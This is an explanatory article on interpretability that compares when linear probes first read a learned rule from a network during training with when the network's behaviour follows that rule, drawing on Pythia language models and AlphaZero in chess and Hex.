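# When a learned rule becomes linearly readable during training, compared with when the model starts to follow it

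## What it means to read a rule from a network, and how the two dates are set

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out whether that activity carries a particular piece of information. A behavioural test measures how often the network's output follows a rule. Researchers can run both tests on each copy of a network saved during training and compare two dates, the training step at which the probe first succeeds and the step at which the behavioural test first does. Such comparisons exist for the game-playing program AlphaZero, for small networks that learn arithmetic, and for language models. Which date comes first varies between these comparisons, partly because the networks differ and partly because researchers set the dates in different ways.

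Many studies of how language models develop measure only output. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Read Out* that this can date a capability too late, because a model's internal state may separate right answers from wrong ones before its last layer can express the difference. Judging that argument, or any claim about the order of the two dates, requires knowing what a probe measures.

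### Hidden states, checkpoints and probes

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer in a stack then revises the list, bringing in information from earlier tokens. The list at a given layer is called a hidden state, and "activations" is the general word for the numbers a network computes as it processes its input. Pythia-1B, an openly available language model with about a billion weights, has 16 layers, and each hidden state holds 2,048 numbers. The readout, applied after the last layer, is a linear map with one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies the hidden state by that token's row, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The model predicts the token with the highest score.

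The weights start out random. At each training step the software feeds in a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted each next token, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights at one step, and the step 0 checkpoint is from before any training.

Take subject–verb agreement as the rule. After "The keys to the cabinet" the correct verb is "are", although the nearest noun is singular. To build a probe, a researcher runs a few hundred such prompts through one checkpoint, records the final hidden state *h* for each, and labels each prompt "singular" or "plural". The probe is a list of weights *w*, as long as *h*, and a single number *b*. Fitting it means choosing *w* and *b* so that

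p(plural | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out near 1 for the plural prompts and near 0 for the singular ones. The formula gives exactly one half where w·h + b = 0, so the probe splits the space of hidden states with a flat boundary, which is why it counts as linear. For more than two labels the probe needs a row of weights per label, and Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write it as softmax(Ah + b), where the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear classifier probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.

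Readability is the probe's accuracy on cases held out from the fitting. He and colleagues use 320 simple agreement prompts on Pythia-6.9B, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers each. They fit the probe five times, each time on about four fifths of the prompts, or some 256. With so few points in 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can reproduce almost any labelling, even a random one, so high accuracy on the fitting prompts would not show that the rule is readable. They also keep all prompts with the same head noun on the same side of the split, because otherwise the probe could score well by memorising individual nouns such as "keys".

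Behavioural competence is measured on the same prompts without a probe. The researcher checks whether the model scores "are" above "is"; guessing gives 50 per cent. This comparison depends only on the sign of h·(w_are − w_is), where the two *w*'s are the readout's rows for the two verbs. Like the probe, the model therefore divides the space of hidden states with a flat cut, but it learns its cut from next-token prediction rather than from the researcher's labels. If hidden states for singular and plural subjects lie far apart along a direction at right angles to w_are − w_is, a probe can score 100 per cent while the model's output stays at chance.

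Despite such a gap, the information can still reach the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give a small example in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. The correct answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. Answer 1 therefore scores −2 or −1, so the model always outputs 0 and is wrong half the time. The correct answer can still be read from answer 1's score, but a behavioural test that records only the winning token misses this.

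### Three things a probe may read

The label "plural" describes the input. The agreement rule needs this feature, but a network may represent it for reasons unrelated to verbs, since plural nouns also go with words like "these" and "many". The board game Hex gives a clearer example. Players try to build a chain of pieces across the board, and a "bridge" is two pieces with two open cells between them, so that if the opponent fills one cell, the player can still connect through the other. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) train a probe to tell whether a bridge is on the board. In their behavioural test, the opponent plays into the bridge, and they check whether AlphaZero makes the connecting reply. They say they ran both tests because a network could register the pattern without linking it to the reply.

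A probe may instead predict what the rule requires in a given case, such as that the verb should be "are" or that the reply should be a particular cell. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) uses a probe to predict the correct output token in eight tasks, including sorting and addition. Predicting what the rule requires in new cases comes close to finding the rule, because it depends on combining the features correctly.

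However, the probe itself may be computing the rule. In one task from He and colleagues, the probe predicts which of two numbers is greater, say 64 or 84. On an untrained Pythia-6.9B, it already scores between 86 and 89 per cent on this and two similar number tasks. He and colleagues attribute this to the same numbers recurring in the fitting and test prompts, which lets the probe learn a value for each number from its token. A linear probe can then subtract one value from the other and look at the sign, needing only the numbers' identities from the network. They therefore do not treat these results as evidence that the model encodes the comparison.

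Subject-verb agreement has the same problem. In the simple prompts, every plural subject takes "are" and every singular subject takes "is", so the labels for the feature and the verdict are identical, and the probe's accuracy doesn't show which of the two it has learned to detect.

A probe can also look for an intermediate quantity, which appears in neither the input nor the answer. For example, someone who adds 57 and 68 column by column gets 15 in the units column and carries a 1. Finding that carry in a network would be good evidence that it has part of a procedure for addition, though it may still get the tens column wrong. We learn less from failing to find the carry, since the network may add by some other method.

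These differences determine how surprising a result is. A network needs the relevant features to follow a rule, so one would roughly expect them to become readable before its behaviour is correct. Finding a readable verdict before correct behaviour is a stronger result, provided the probe has not computed the verdict itself.

### The Pythia checkpoints

Much of the evidence on language models comes from *Pythia*, a family of models built for studying training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. They trained each size once on the Pile, a large public text collection, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. All models trained on the same version received the same text in the same order. Each step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and training runs for 143,000 steps, about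 300 billion tokens in all.

Each model has 154 public checkpoints: step 0, then steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling up to 512, then every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. The checkpoints are close together only at the very start of training. Between steps 512 and 1,000, for example, the model trains on about a billion tokens with no checkpoint saved.

If two things happen between neighbouring checkpoints, the saved checkpoints can't show which came first. Suppose a probe and the model's output both fail a test at step 512 and both pass it at step 1,000. They get the same date, although either could have passed first by up to 487 steps. If the probe instead first passes at step 512 and the output at step 1,000, the order is clear, assuming neither curve dips in between, but the size of the gap is not. The probe may have passed at any step from 257 to 512 and the output at any step from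 513 to 1,000, so the apparent gap of 488 steps could be anything from 1 to 743. He and colleagues report such a case, writing that the lead "spans a single checkpoint that the grid cannot resolve".

Studies often test only some of the checkpoints, because running every test on all of them takes a lot of computing time. He and colleagues follow their main probes over 32 of the 154 checkpoints, which are up to 14,000 steps apart late in training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how Pythia models handle ambiguous words, covers all 154 for a 14-million-weight model added to the family later, but only 20 for the larger models.

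### Controls on the probe

The simplest control is to run the probe on the untrained network. Its accuracy there, the step-0 baseline, shows what is readable before any learning, and it can be very high. In another task from He and colleagues, Lisa and Jane go to a store, Jane waits, and the text breaks off at "Lisa gave the ring to". The model should continue with "Jane", and the probe has to tell whether the recipient was the first or the second name. On the untrained Pythia-6.9B, the probe is right 93 per cent of the time. Random weights evidently preserve enough information about word positions for a fitted classifier to use. A score of 95 per cent at a later checkpoint would therefore be almost no evidence of learning, and a probe that starts so close to 100 per cent has little room to show any.

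A probe may also memorise. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) illustrates this with a part-of-speech probe, which can label "walk" a verb by recognising the word, with no information about its role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang measure memorisation with a control task, in which they give every word a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

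Their results on ELMo, a 2018 language model, show why most researchers on this question use linear probes. A linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real labels and 71.2 per cent of the random ones right, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the larger one could have learned nearly any labelling. Selectivity can also reverse a ranking. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0 points). The same could happen between two checkpoints if word identity becomes easier to read during training and this raises both accuracies.

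The control can scramble the inputs instead of the labels. Lovering and colleagues apply the same random shuffle to the cells of every Hex board, which keeps all the information but destroys the patterns that matter in the game.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control, which makes the control a memory exercise that hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its own method scored 74.48 per cent on them, which made it look like the least selective of the probes it compared, although other tests in the same study pointed the opposite way. The objection is reasonable, because a random label that depends only on the word is easy to recover from any hidden state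 that carries the word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the standard check, and selectivity remains a useful rough guide to how much a probe can do unaided. For dating, though, the step-0 baseline matters more, because the question is about change during training.

Researchers must also decide whether to train one probe or many. Ravulapalli and Chadha distinguish a refitted probe, trained anew at each checkpoint, from a frozen probe, trained once and applied unchanged to all of them. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers. At step 1,000 the first number separates singular from plural. At step 2,000 the second number does so equally well, and the first has become noise. A refitted probe scores 100 per cent both times, but a probe frozen at step 1,000 falls to 50 per cent at step 2,000. In this comparison,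 readability usually means that a refitted probe succeeds, which shows that some flat boundary works at that checkpoint. A frozen probe tests only whether the old boundary still works, so a drop in its score is not evidence that the network has lost information.

The choice of layer can also distort a curve. If a researcher tries every layer and reports the one with the best test score, chance inflates that score. Ravulapalli and Chadha set aside one of their older plots for this reason. Choosing the layer on separate data removes this bias, but the chosen layer may still change between checkpoints, so that the curve tracks different parts of the network at different times.

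### Onset, lead and the choice of criterion

The onset of a curve is the first checkpoint at which it meets a stated criterion. The lead is the behavioural onset minus the readability onset, in training steps, so it is positive when readability comes first. Both onsets, and therefore the lead, depend on the choice of criterion, and there is no agreed standard for choosing one.

Billa dates a skill to the first checkpoint at which accuracy reaches 50 per cent and stays there for three checkpoints running, and calls this "simply a practical choice". Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, adapt a rule from research on children, which dates a word to the age at which half of them produce it. They date a word to the point where the model's score is halfway between chance and its best for that word, and they fit an S-shaped curve so that the date can fall between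 saved steps. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) averages the dates from ten cutoffs, from 50 to 95 per cent of the way from chance to the best score, to depend less on any one cutoff. To date word categories in the readout, He and colleagues require accuracy at least 5 points above the curve's starting value and at least 55 per cent, again for three checkpoints running.

An invented example shows how much can hang on this. A probe and a behavioural test give the following accuracies, in per cent:

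| Training step | 0 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 70 | 71 | 73 | 84 | 92 | 94 |
| Behaviour | 50 | 50 | 60 | 74 | 80 | 80 |

Three reasonable criteria turn these numbers into three different orders:

| Criterion | Probe must reach | Probe onset | Behaviour must reach | Behavioural onset | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reaches 75 per cent | 75 | 2,000 | 75 | 4,000 | +2,000 |
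| Halfway through its own rise | 82 | 2,000 | 65 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 5 points above its own start | 75 | 2,000 | 55 | 1,000 | −1,000 |

The probe's onset is step 2,000 every time, and only the behavioural date changes. With a fixed threshold of 75 per cent, the probe seems to come first, largely because it started at 70 and had to rise only 5 points, while behaviour started at chance and had to rise 25. Behaviour was also only one point below the threshold at step 2,000. If the criterion required three consecutive checkpoints above 75 per cent, as Billa and He et al. require for their own thresholds, behaviour would have no onset, because the record ends after two such checkpoints.

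The halfway rule removes the head start, but it makes the date depend on how training ends. If behaviour had later reached 100 per cent, its halfway point would have risen from 65 to 75 and its onset would have moved from step 2,000 to step 4,000, even with the same earlier measurements. The rule of 5 points above the start detects the first sign of learning but is the most sensitive to noise. On a test with 100 cases, chance performance has a standard error of 5 points. A single reading can therefore exceed the threshold through noise alone, so the rule also requires the rise to last.

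The choice of measure can affect the date as much as the threshold does. Billa also dated the same skills by the probability the model gave to the correct answer, taking the midpoint of that curve on a logarithmic scale, and got onsets 3 to 15 times earlier than with accuracy. At those earlier dates the models typically got between 0 and 15 per cent of the answers right. Accuracy can also be strict or lenient. For instance, a test may require the whole answer while the probe requires only one token of it. The random starting weights affect the dates too. Billa found that the onsets of the harder tasks typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps over three runs of the same training.

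The spacing between checkpoints adds further uncertainty to the leads in the invented example. Under the 75 per cent criterion, the probe crossed between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and behaviour crossed between steps 2,000 and 4,000, so the true lead could be anywhere from nearly zero to nearly 3,000 steps. Under the halfway rule, the two dates tie, but either crossing could have come first by almost 1,000 steps. A claim that one date precedes the other is strong when the order holds under a different criterion and the gap spans several checkpoints. Otherwise, the two full curves, including their values at step 0, are more informative than a pair of dates.

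## AlphaZero learning chess: concepts and play change in the same period

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed its network at many points in training for concepts that human players use, and studied how its play changed. Many of the concepts became readable in the same period in which AlphaZero took up standard openings and began to beat its earlier versions easily. However, the measurements are too coarse and too loosely matched to show which change came first.

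### How AlphaZero works

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes in a chess position, the preceding positions, and details such as castling rights. Its policy head gives a probability for each move, and its value head gives a number between −1 and 1 that forecasts the game's result.

Both heads work from the output of the same 20 blocks, which process the position one after another. Each block computes a correction and adds it to what it received:

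z_(d+1) = z_d + f_d(z_d)

Here z_d is the list of activations after block d, z_0 is the input and f_d is the block's correction. Because each block adds its correction to the previous activations, information passes from block to block unless a correction cancels or obscures it.

The search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, tries out sequences of moves from the current position. It uses the policy head to choose which moves to explore and the value head to evaluate the positions it reaches, then produces a revised set of move probabilities. During training, AlphaZero plays itself using this search. Training then adjusts the network so that the policy head's output is closer to the search's probabilities and the value head's output is closer to the game's actual result. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

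McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero for one million steps of 4,096 positions each. Every 1,000 steps, they updated the network that generated the training games, so the training data changed as the network's play changed. A network that often gives pieces away, for example, learns from games full of such blunders. Unlike in Pythia, where the training text is fixed, an improvement in one skill can quickly affect what the network learns about the rest of the game.

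### What the probes measured

Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that scores positions with a formula written by people. These concepts include the total score and components such as material (the value of the pieces), mobility, king safety and threats. McGrath and colleagues added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether the player to move is in check or can capture the opponent's queen. A computer can calculate the correct label for each concept in any position.

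For each concept, they took about 100,000 training positions from a database of human games, with fewer for some rare yes-or-no concepts, and tested the probe on another 30,000. They refitted the probe for every layer of every checkpoint they examined. The fitting minimised the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes many weights to zero and makes the probe "sparse". For numerical concepts, the score is

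r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the correct value for a position, ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average of the correct values. A probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0, which turns 90 per cent correct into 0.8.

The "what–when–where" plots, one per concept, show the probe's score at each layer and training step. They include the step-0 baseline and, as layer 0, the probe's score on the raw board. In a further control with random labels, the probes scored zero everywhere, so their scores on the real concepts did not come from memorising positions. The board already determines every label, so training can't add information about the concepts. A rising score means the network has put this information into a form that a linear probe can use.

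Piece counts are an exception because they are linearly readable from the start. The input has a separate grid for each kind of piece, with a 1 on every square where such a piece stands. The difference in the number of pawns between the two sides is then one sum minus another, which a linear probe can compute from the raw board. We can therefore date only when the network starts to use piece counts.

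### When the concepts became readable

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the preprint of the same study, gives the fullest account of the timing. Stockfish's total score became readable after about 16,000 steps. Its r² passed 0.75 by 64,000 steps and levelled off near 128,000, about an eighth of the way through training. Many other concepts stayed hard to read until around 32,000 steps, then quickly became easier to read. McGrath and colleagues liken the burst of learning in this period to a phase transition, though a steep curve alone does not establish one.

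Some concepts came later. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) highlights the plot for the "bishop pair" concept, which is whether a player still has both bishops. This concept is most readable very late in training, in the middle to late layers.

### How play changed

McGrath and colleagues used three kinds of evidence about AlphaZero's judgement and play. For the first, they tried to reproduce the value head's output v from six Stockfish concepts:

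v ≈ tanh(w_1c_1 + … + w_6c_6 + b)

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, as it does in the value head. McGrath and colleagues scaled the concepts to the same spread and refitted the weights at each checkpoint, so a larger weight means that the concept contributes more to the prediction of AlphaZero's evaluation. The weights for material and space (roughly, control of territory) differed reliably from zero by step 2,000. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility differed reliably from zero only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially only from 32,000. McGrath and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero largely learned the importance of material between 10,000 and 30,000 steps.

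The second kind of evidence is the policy head's choice of opening moves. For roughly the first 25,000 steps, it spread its probability almost evenly over all 20 legal first moves. It then quickly came to favour 1. e4 and 1. d4, the two-square central pawn advances that people play most often as first moves. Black's replies to 1. e4 changed in the same way. Four standard replies together had 20 per cent of the probability at the start, as an even spread over 20 moves would give. Their share rose to 80 per cent between 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

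Finally, different checkpoints played each other, with 100 games per pairing. The 32,000-step network beat the 16,000-step network in every game. The 64,000-step network won 79 games against the 32,000-step network, drew 20 and lost 1. By the standard formula, that is a gap of about 360 points in Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength. For 128,000 against 64,000 steps, the published tally is 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses. This adds up to only 80 games, not 100, but it would imply a smaller gap of about 215 points.

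Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, assessed these games before seeing the other results. He judged that the 16,000-step network valued pieces crudely and lost material in complicated exchanges, while the 32,000-step network valued them reliably. In his view, the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety, and by 128,000 steps the network was much better at predicting which attacks would succeed. His assessment agrees well with the order in which the value-head weights grew.

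| Training steps | Probes | Value head | Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,000 | Most concepts hard to read | Material and space count from 2,000; other weights still small | Opening moves close to an even spread |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | Total score becoming readable | Material largely learned by 30,000 | Standard openings emerge from 25,000; later network wins 100–0 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | Many concepts rise; total score passes 0.75 | King safety, threats and mobility gain weight | Standard openings established by 60,000; later network wins 79, loses 1 |
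| 64,000 to 128,000 | Total score levels off | Piece values approach those in chess books | Better judgement of attacks; smaller gain in strength |

### Whether the changes coincide

Over a run of a million steps, the changes fall close together, with much of the movement between about 16,000 and 64,000 steps, but the measurements are too widely spaced to show which came first. The networks that played each other had each trained twice as long as the one before, and many of the probe measurements come from the same steps. Suppose the probe for the total score had an r² below 0.75 at step 32,000 and above it at step 64,000. It could have crossed 0.75 at any point in between. The standard replies to 1. e4 were established by about step 60,000, so the probe could have come first by up to 28,000 steps, or play could have come first by up to 4,000.

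Whether play improves before concepts become readable also depends on which change in play we date. The most lopsided match was between the 16,000-step and 32,000-step networks, so by that measure play improved before many concepts began their main rise in readability, around step 32,000. This doesn't show AlphaZero using a concept before a probe could find it, because Kramnik attributed the improvement to material, and piece counts were readable throughout.

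A more basic difficulty is that the behaviours don't correspond to particular concepts. Choosing 1. e4 does not test whether the network recognises a threat to a queen, and opening choices often have no single right answer. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main replies that many experts consider equally good. Of four networks trained from different random starting weights, two assigned about 90 per cent probability to one reply, and two assigned nearly as much to the other. A matched test would collect positions in which the opponent's queen can safely be captured and count how often each checkpoint's policy head selects the capture. Lovering and colleagues built tests of this kind for Hex and found that correct play appeared before the concept was readable, the opposite of the order usually expected.

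The value-head regression comes closest to a matched comparison, because it uses concepts that McGrath and colleagues also probed. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility grew at about the same time as the probe scores. But a weight only shows that the concept and AlphaZero's evaluation vary together. A player with mobile pieces often has other advantages, and the value head could be responding to one that is not among the six concepts. To show that it uses mobility, researchers would have to change the network's representation of mobility and check that the evaluation changes.

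The choice of positions may also make concepts appear later in the probe results. The test positions come from human games, but early in training the network has mostly seen its own disorderly games. It might represent threats well in positions like those but not in positions from competent human play.

Later work on a different chess network shows that the quality of play can change greatly while the readability of concepts stays almost the same. Maia-2 predicts the moves of human players and takes a player's rating as an input, so the same weights can imitate a beginner or an expert. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) probed it for 172 chess concepts at 11 rating levels. Average probe accuracy was about 96 per cent and barely changed with the rating. On the same kind of positions, Maia-2 chose the best move 14.4 per cent of the time at ratings below 1200 and 89.4 per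 cent at 1800 to 1999. Part of this gap comes from the selection, since Jiao and colleagues used only positions in which the lowest setting blundered and higher settings found the best move. But retraining only the final layer, which scores the moves, raised the low-rating figure to 82.8 per cent on new positions, so the information needed for better moves was available and the original final layer did not turn it into those moves. Maia-2's skill varied with an input rather than with training, so the experiment can't show when concepts or play changed in AlphaZero.

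### Why some concepts become less readable in later layers

For most concepts in AlphaZero, the probe score rises over about the first ten blocks and then stays level. But in well-trained networks, the scores for threats and imbalance (Stockfish's adjustment for particular combinations of pieces) fall in the later blocks. The score for threats also rises early in training, then falls as AlphaZero gets stronger.

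One likely reason is that the later blocks no longer need the concept. The network outputs move probabilities and an evaluation, so a description of the board is useful only as an intermediate step. Once an early block has registered a threat to the queen, later blocks can raise the scores of moves that save it, and the threat itself no longer has to be readable. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later blocks either select moves or compute features outside the study's set of concepts. The results for imbalance fit this explanation. Its weight in the value-head regression rose slightly at 32,000 steps and soon returned to about zero, and a probe could read it from early layers but not from the last one. By contrast, a checkmate threat, which bears directly on what to play, becomes more readable all the way through the network.

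Evidence from Leela Chess Zero, an open project modelled on AlphaZero, also suggests that move choice depends heavily on the late layers. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations after each layer of a trained 15-layer Leela network straight into the policy head, then had the resulting players compete. The Elo rating rose from 351 at the input to 993 after the sixth layer, then barely changed, reaching 1,082 after the eleventh. The last four layers raised it to 2,268. These ratings may understate what the earlier layers contain, because the policy head learned to read only the final layer's format. Even so, a steep rise at the end is what one would expect if late layers turn knowledge of the position into a choice of move.

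The other likely reason is that AlphaZero learns to evaluate positions more accurately than Stockfish's formula does. The label for threats comes from fixed rules, but an attack on a piece may be harmless if the attacker would lose more by carrying it out. A network that learns this distinction will agree less with the label, so r² will fall even though the network's evaluation has improved. McGrath and colleagues found signs of such a mismatch in the total score. The probe's largest errors included 12 positions that it rated as better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen during an exchange. Stockfish's formula need not account for such exchanges because its search handles them, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to take the next few moves into account.

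Both explanations are plausible, and we can partly distinguish them by comparing layers. If later blocks discard a concept, it should stay readable in earlier layers, as imbalance does. If the network's own version of the concept has diverged from the label, readability could fall in every layer that holds the new version. In either case, a falling score is not evidence that AlphaZero has forgotten something it needs. Someone who probed only the last layer of the finished network might wrongly conclude that AlphaZero had never represented imbalance.

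Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar fall in a chess network with 270 million weights. Their probes for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre, were right about 80 to 85 per cent of the time in early layers and typically 50 to 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18. They infer that the network's later representations become "alien" to human thinking. A simpler possible explanation is that later layers drop information they have already used. They studied a single trained network, so their data show how readability changes with depth, but not how it changes during training.

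### Replications in open networks

DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's weights, so other researchers can't repeat the measurements on the same network. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, instead used a family of Leela Chess Zero networks with almost the same design. They probed 12 checkpoints for eight chess concepts and a set of random labels, and report a "striking similarity" to the AlphaZero plots. The network first clearly represented whether its own side was in check, and soon afterwards whether either queen was threatened.

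This supports the general pattern in the probe results, but not the exact dates. The number of games behind each Leela checkpoint varies, so Hammersborg and Strümke could not match their checkpoints to AlphaZero's training steps. They also did not test whether each checkpoint acted on the concepts they probed, so it remains uncertain whether concepts become readable before or after they affect play.

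In their earlier study, *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022), Hammersborg and Strümke trained one network on a 4-by-5 board and another on a 6-by-6 board. They took the positions for the probes from self-play, which avoids relying on human games. On the smaller board, material advantage became readable first, then threats to the opponent's queen, and later the chance of checkmate. On the larger board, material advantage and the chance of checkmate were readable before any training. They attribute this partly to connections that carry the input forward, like those in AlphaZero.

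The smaller network also learned to draw almost all its games, which is the correct result with perfect play, but whether it was in check remained only weakly readable throughout training. The researchers suggest that the small board made this concept less important for predicting legal moves. The search may also have compensated for the weak representation, since a search that considers only legal moves already excludes any that leave the king in check. In that case, the program as a whole could follow the rule without its network representing it clearly.

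## AlphaZero learning Hex: the system uses concepts before its network encodes them

Lovering and colleagues built a probe and a behavioural test for each of nine concepts in the board game Hex, and ran them on 21 checkpoints of an AlphaZero program. McGrath and colleagues had no matching behavioural tests for the chess concepts they probed. For most of the Hex concepts, the program's play began to improve before the probe's accuracy did. However, the program chooses its moves using both a network and a search, while the probe reads only the network, so the result doesn't show that a network can act on a concept before a probe can find it.

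### Hex and the nine concepts

Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagons, 9 by 9 in this study. Black tries to connect the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain, and White tries to connect the left and right edges. Pieces never move or leave the board, and a draw is impossible.

An opponent can easily block a chain that grows one adjacent cell at a time, so players learn patterns, called templates, that guarantee a connection. The simplest is the bridge, in which a player can connect two pieces through either of two open cells. The crescent, trapezoid and span are larger templates that work similarly, and an edge template connects a piece to the side of the board.

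Two more concepts concern ladders, in which an attacker places a row of pieces along an edge, threatening with each move to connect to it, and the defender blocks each time. In a "bottleneck", the defender stops the attacker from connecting. In a "ladder escape", a piece already in the ladder's path lets the attacker connect. The last two concepts are dead and captured cells, where a player should not move. Filling a dead cell can't affect the result, and a captured cell in effect already belongs to one player.

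Lovering and colleagues took their networks from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). The main one has eight layers of 512 neurons, and its search builds a tree of only 64 positions before each move. As Black, the program won 92 per cent of its games against MoHex, a strong conventional Hex program. The network's design does not specify which cells are neighbours, so the network has to learn the layout of the board from play.

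### The probes and the forced positions

For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards, using about 2,000 to fit the probes and 500 to test them. They placed the template at different points on an empty board and added random enemy pieces. For the boards without the concept, they kept the same mix of pieces but scattered the ones that had formed the template. They made a short-term version, in which the template connects to the player's edges and using it wins the game, and a long-term version without those connections. The control scrambles the cells of every board in the same way, so a bridge's two pieces no longer lie near each other. The resulting drop in accuracy is the probe's selectivity.

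The behavioural test for each concept uses 100 positions. Both players' chains already reach their edges, so the outcome depends on the template. In a bridge test, White plays at A, and Black wins only by replying at B.

These positions need a forcing threat because AlphaZero's training rewards a slow win as much as a quick one. In one endgame, Black had three bridges and could not lose, yet the program took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. Ignoring a bridge there does not show that the program fails to recognise it. Lovering and colleagues found lower pass rates in positions without the forcing threat, which they attribute to these slower wins.

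Dead and captured cells don't allow a forced test, so the program plays the game out against itself and passes if it never fills those cells. At the end of training, it still failed about a quarter of these tests. It may have represented the moves as useless and played them anyway, since a wasted move doesn't change the result of a game that is already won.

### When play and readability improved

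The program's results on the forced positions began to improve about halfway through the series of checkpoints, and it could use the bridge concept about 60 per cent of the way through. Lovering and colleagues count a score as improved once it is 5 per cent above its baseline. By this criterion, behaviour improved before probe accuracy, although both converged near the end of training. The search also began to pass the tests before the policy head did.

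The scores that the search gave to correct moves rose earlier still. Lovering and colleagues measured this with a z-score:

z = (score of the correct move − average score of all moves) / standard deviation of the scores

They counted the positions in which z was above 1. This is a much easier test to pass than choosing the correct move. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 16 per cent of all moves would have a z above 1, but the program can choose only one. The early rise shows that the correct move's score was increasing relative to the other moves before it became the program's first choice.

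Lovering and colleagues call whatever produced this rise "pre-conceptual" information and checked whether it was knowledge of the board's layout. The network's first layer has a list of weights for each cell, and they tested whether neighbouring cells had similar lists. The similarities began to match the real layout only about halfway through the 20 checkpoints, after the first behavioural improvements, and matched it nearly perfectly by the 15th. The program could therefore win some of the test positions before its network represented the board's layout well, because its search plays out moves under the actual rules, which determine when a chain is complete.

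The ladder escape and bottleneck are exceptions to the general order. Probes detected both easily, but with low selectivity, meaning they did almost as well on scrambled boards. Lovering and colleagues suggest that this is because ladders occur along the edges and have fewer possible arrangements. A probe can then recognise particular arrangements even if the network has learned nothing about ladders, so early detection of these two concepts is weak evidence that the network encodes them.

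The program's overall playing strength, measured in Elo, rose at about the same time as probe accuracy. In chess, general strength and readability also improved in the same period. In Hex, only the tests of individual concepts showed that the system used concepts before probes could read them from its network.

### How a concept could pass from search to network

Lovering and colleagues propose that the search discovers the concepts and the network absorbs them by learning to imitate it. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, shows how this could work:

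loss = (g − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

In the first term, g is the game's result and v is the value head's prediction of it. In the second, π(a) is the search's probability for move a, p(a) is the policy head's probability for the same move, and the sum runs over all moves. The last term penalises large weights.

Suppose White has just played into a bridge at A. The search tries Black's reply at B, finds that it wins, and gives it a probability of 0.9, while the policy head gives it only 0.02. This move adds −0.9 × log 0.02, or about 3.5, to the loss. Raising the policy head's probability to 0.5 would cut that to about 0.6, so training changes the weights to make B more probable. The same happens with bridges all over the board. A network that encodes the general pattern can predict the search's choice for all of them, including new ones, and a probe can then find the pattern in its activations.

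In this account, the search only has to find that B wins in the current position, which takes one move of lookahead in a forced bridge test. It doesn't need a general concept of a bridge. The network learns the general rule from many such search results.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, showed that a network can learn to play as well as a search in this way. They ran a search that used no network and simulated 10,000 games per move on a 9-by-9 Hex board, then trained a network on 400,000 positions to predict the search's moves. Without any lookahead, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search, so the two were about equally strong. When they used the network to guide the search, the combination beat the original search in 97 per cent of games. Networks from later rounds of this process also beat searches from earlier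 rounds.

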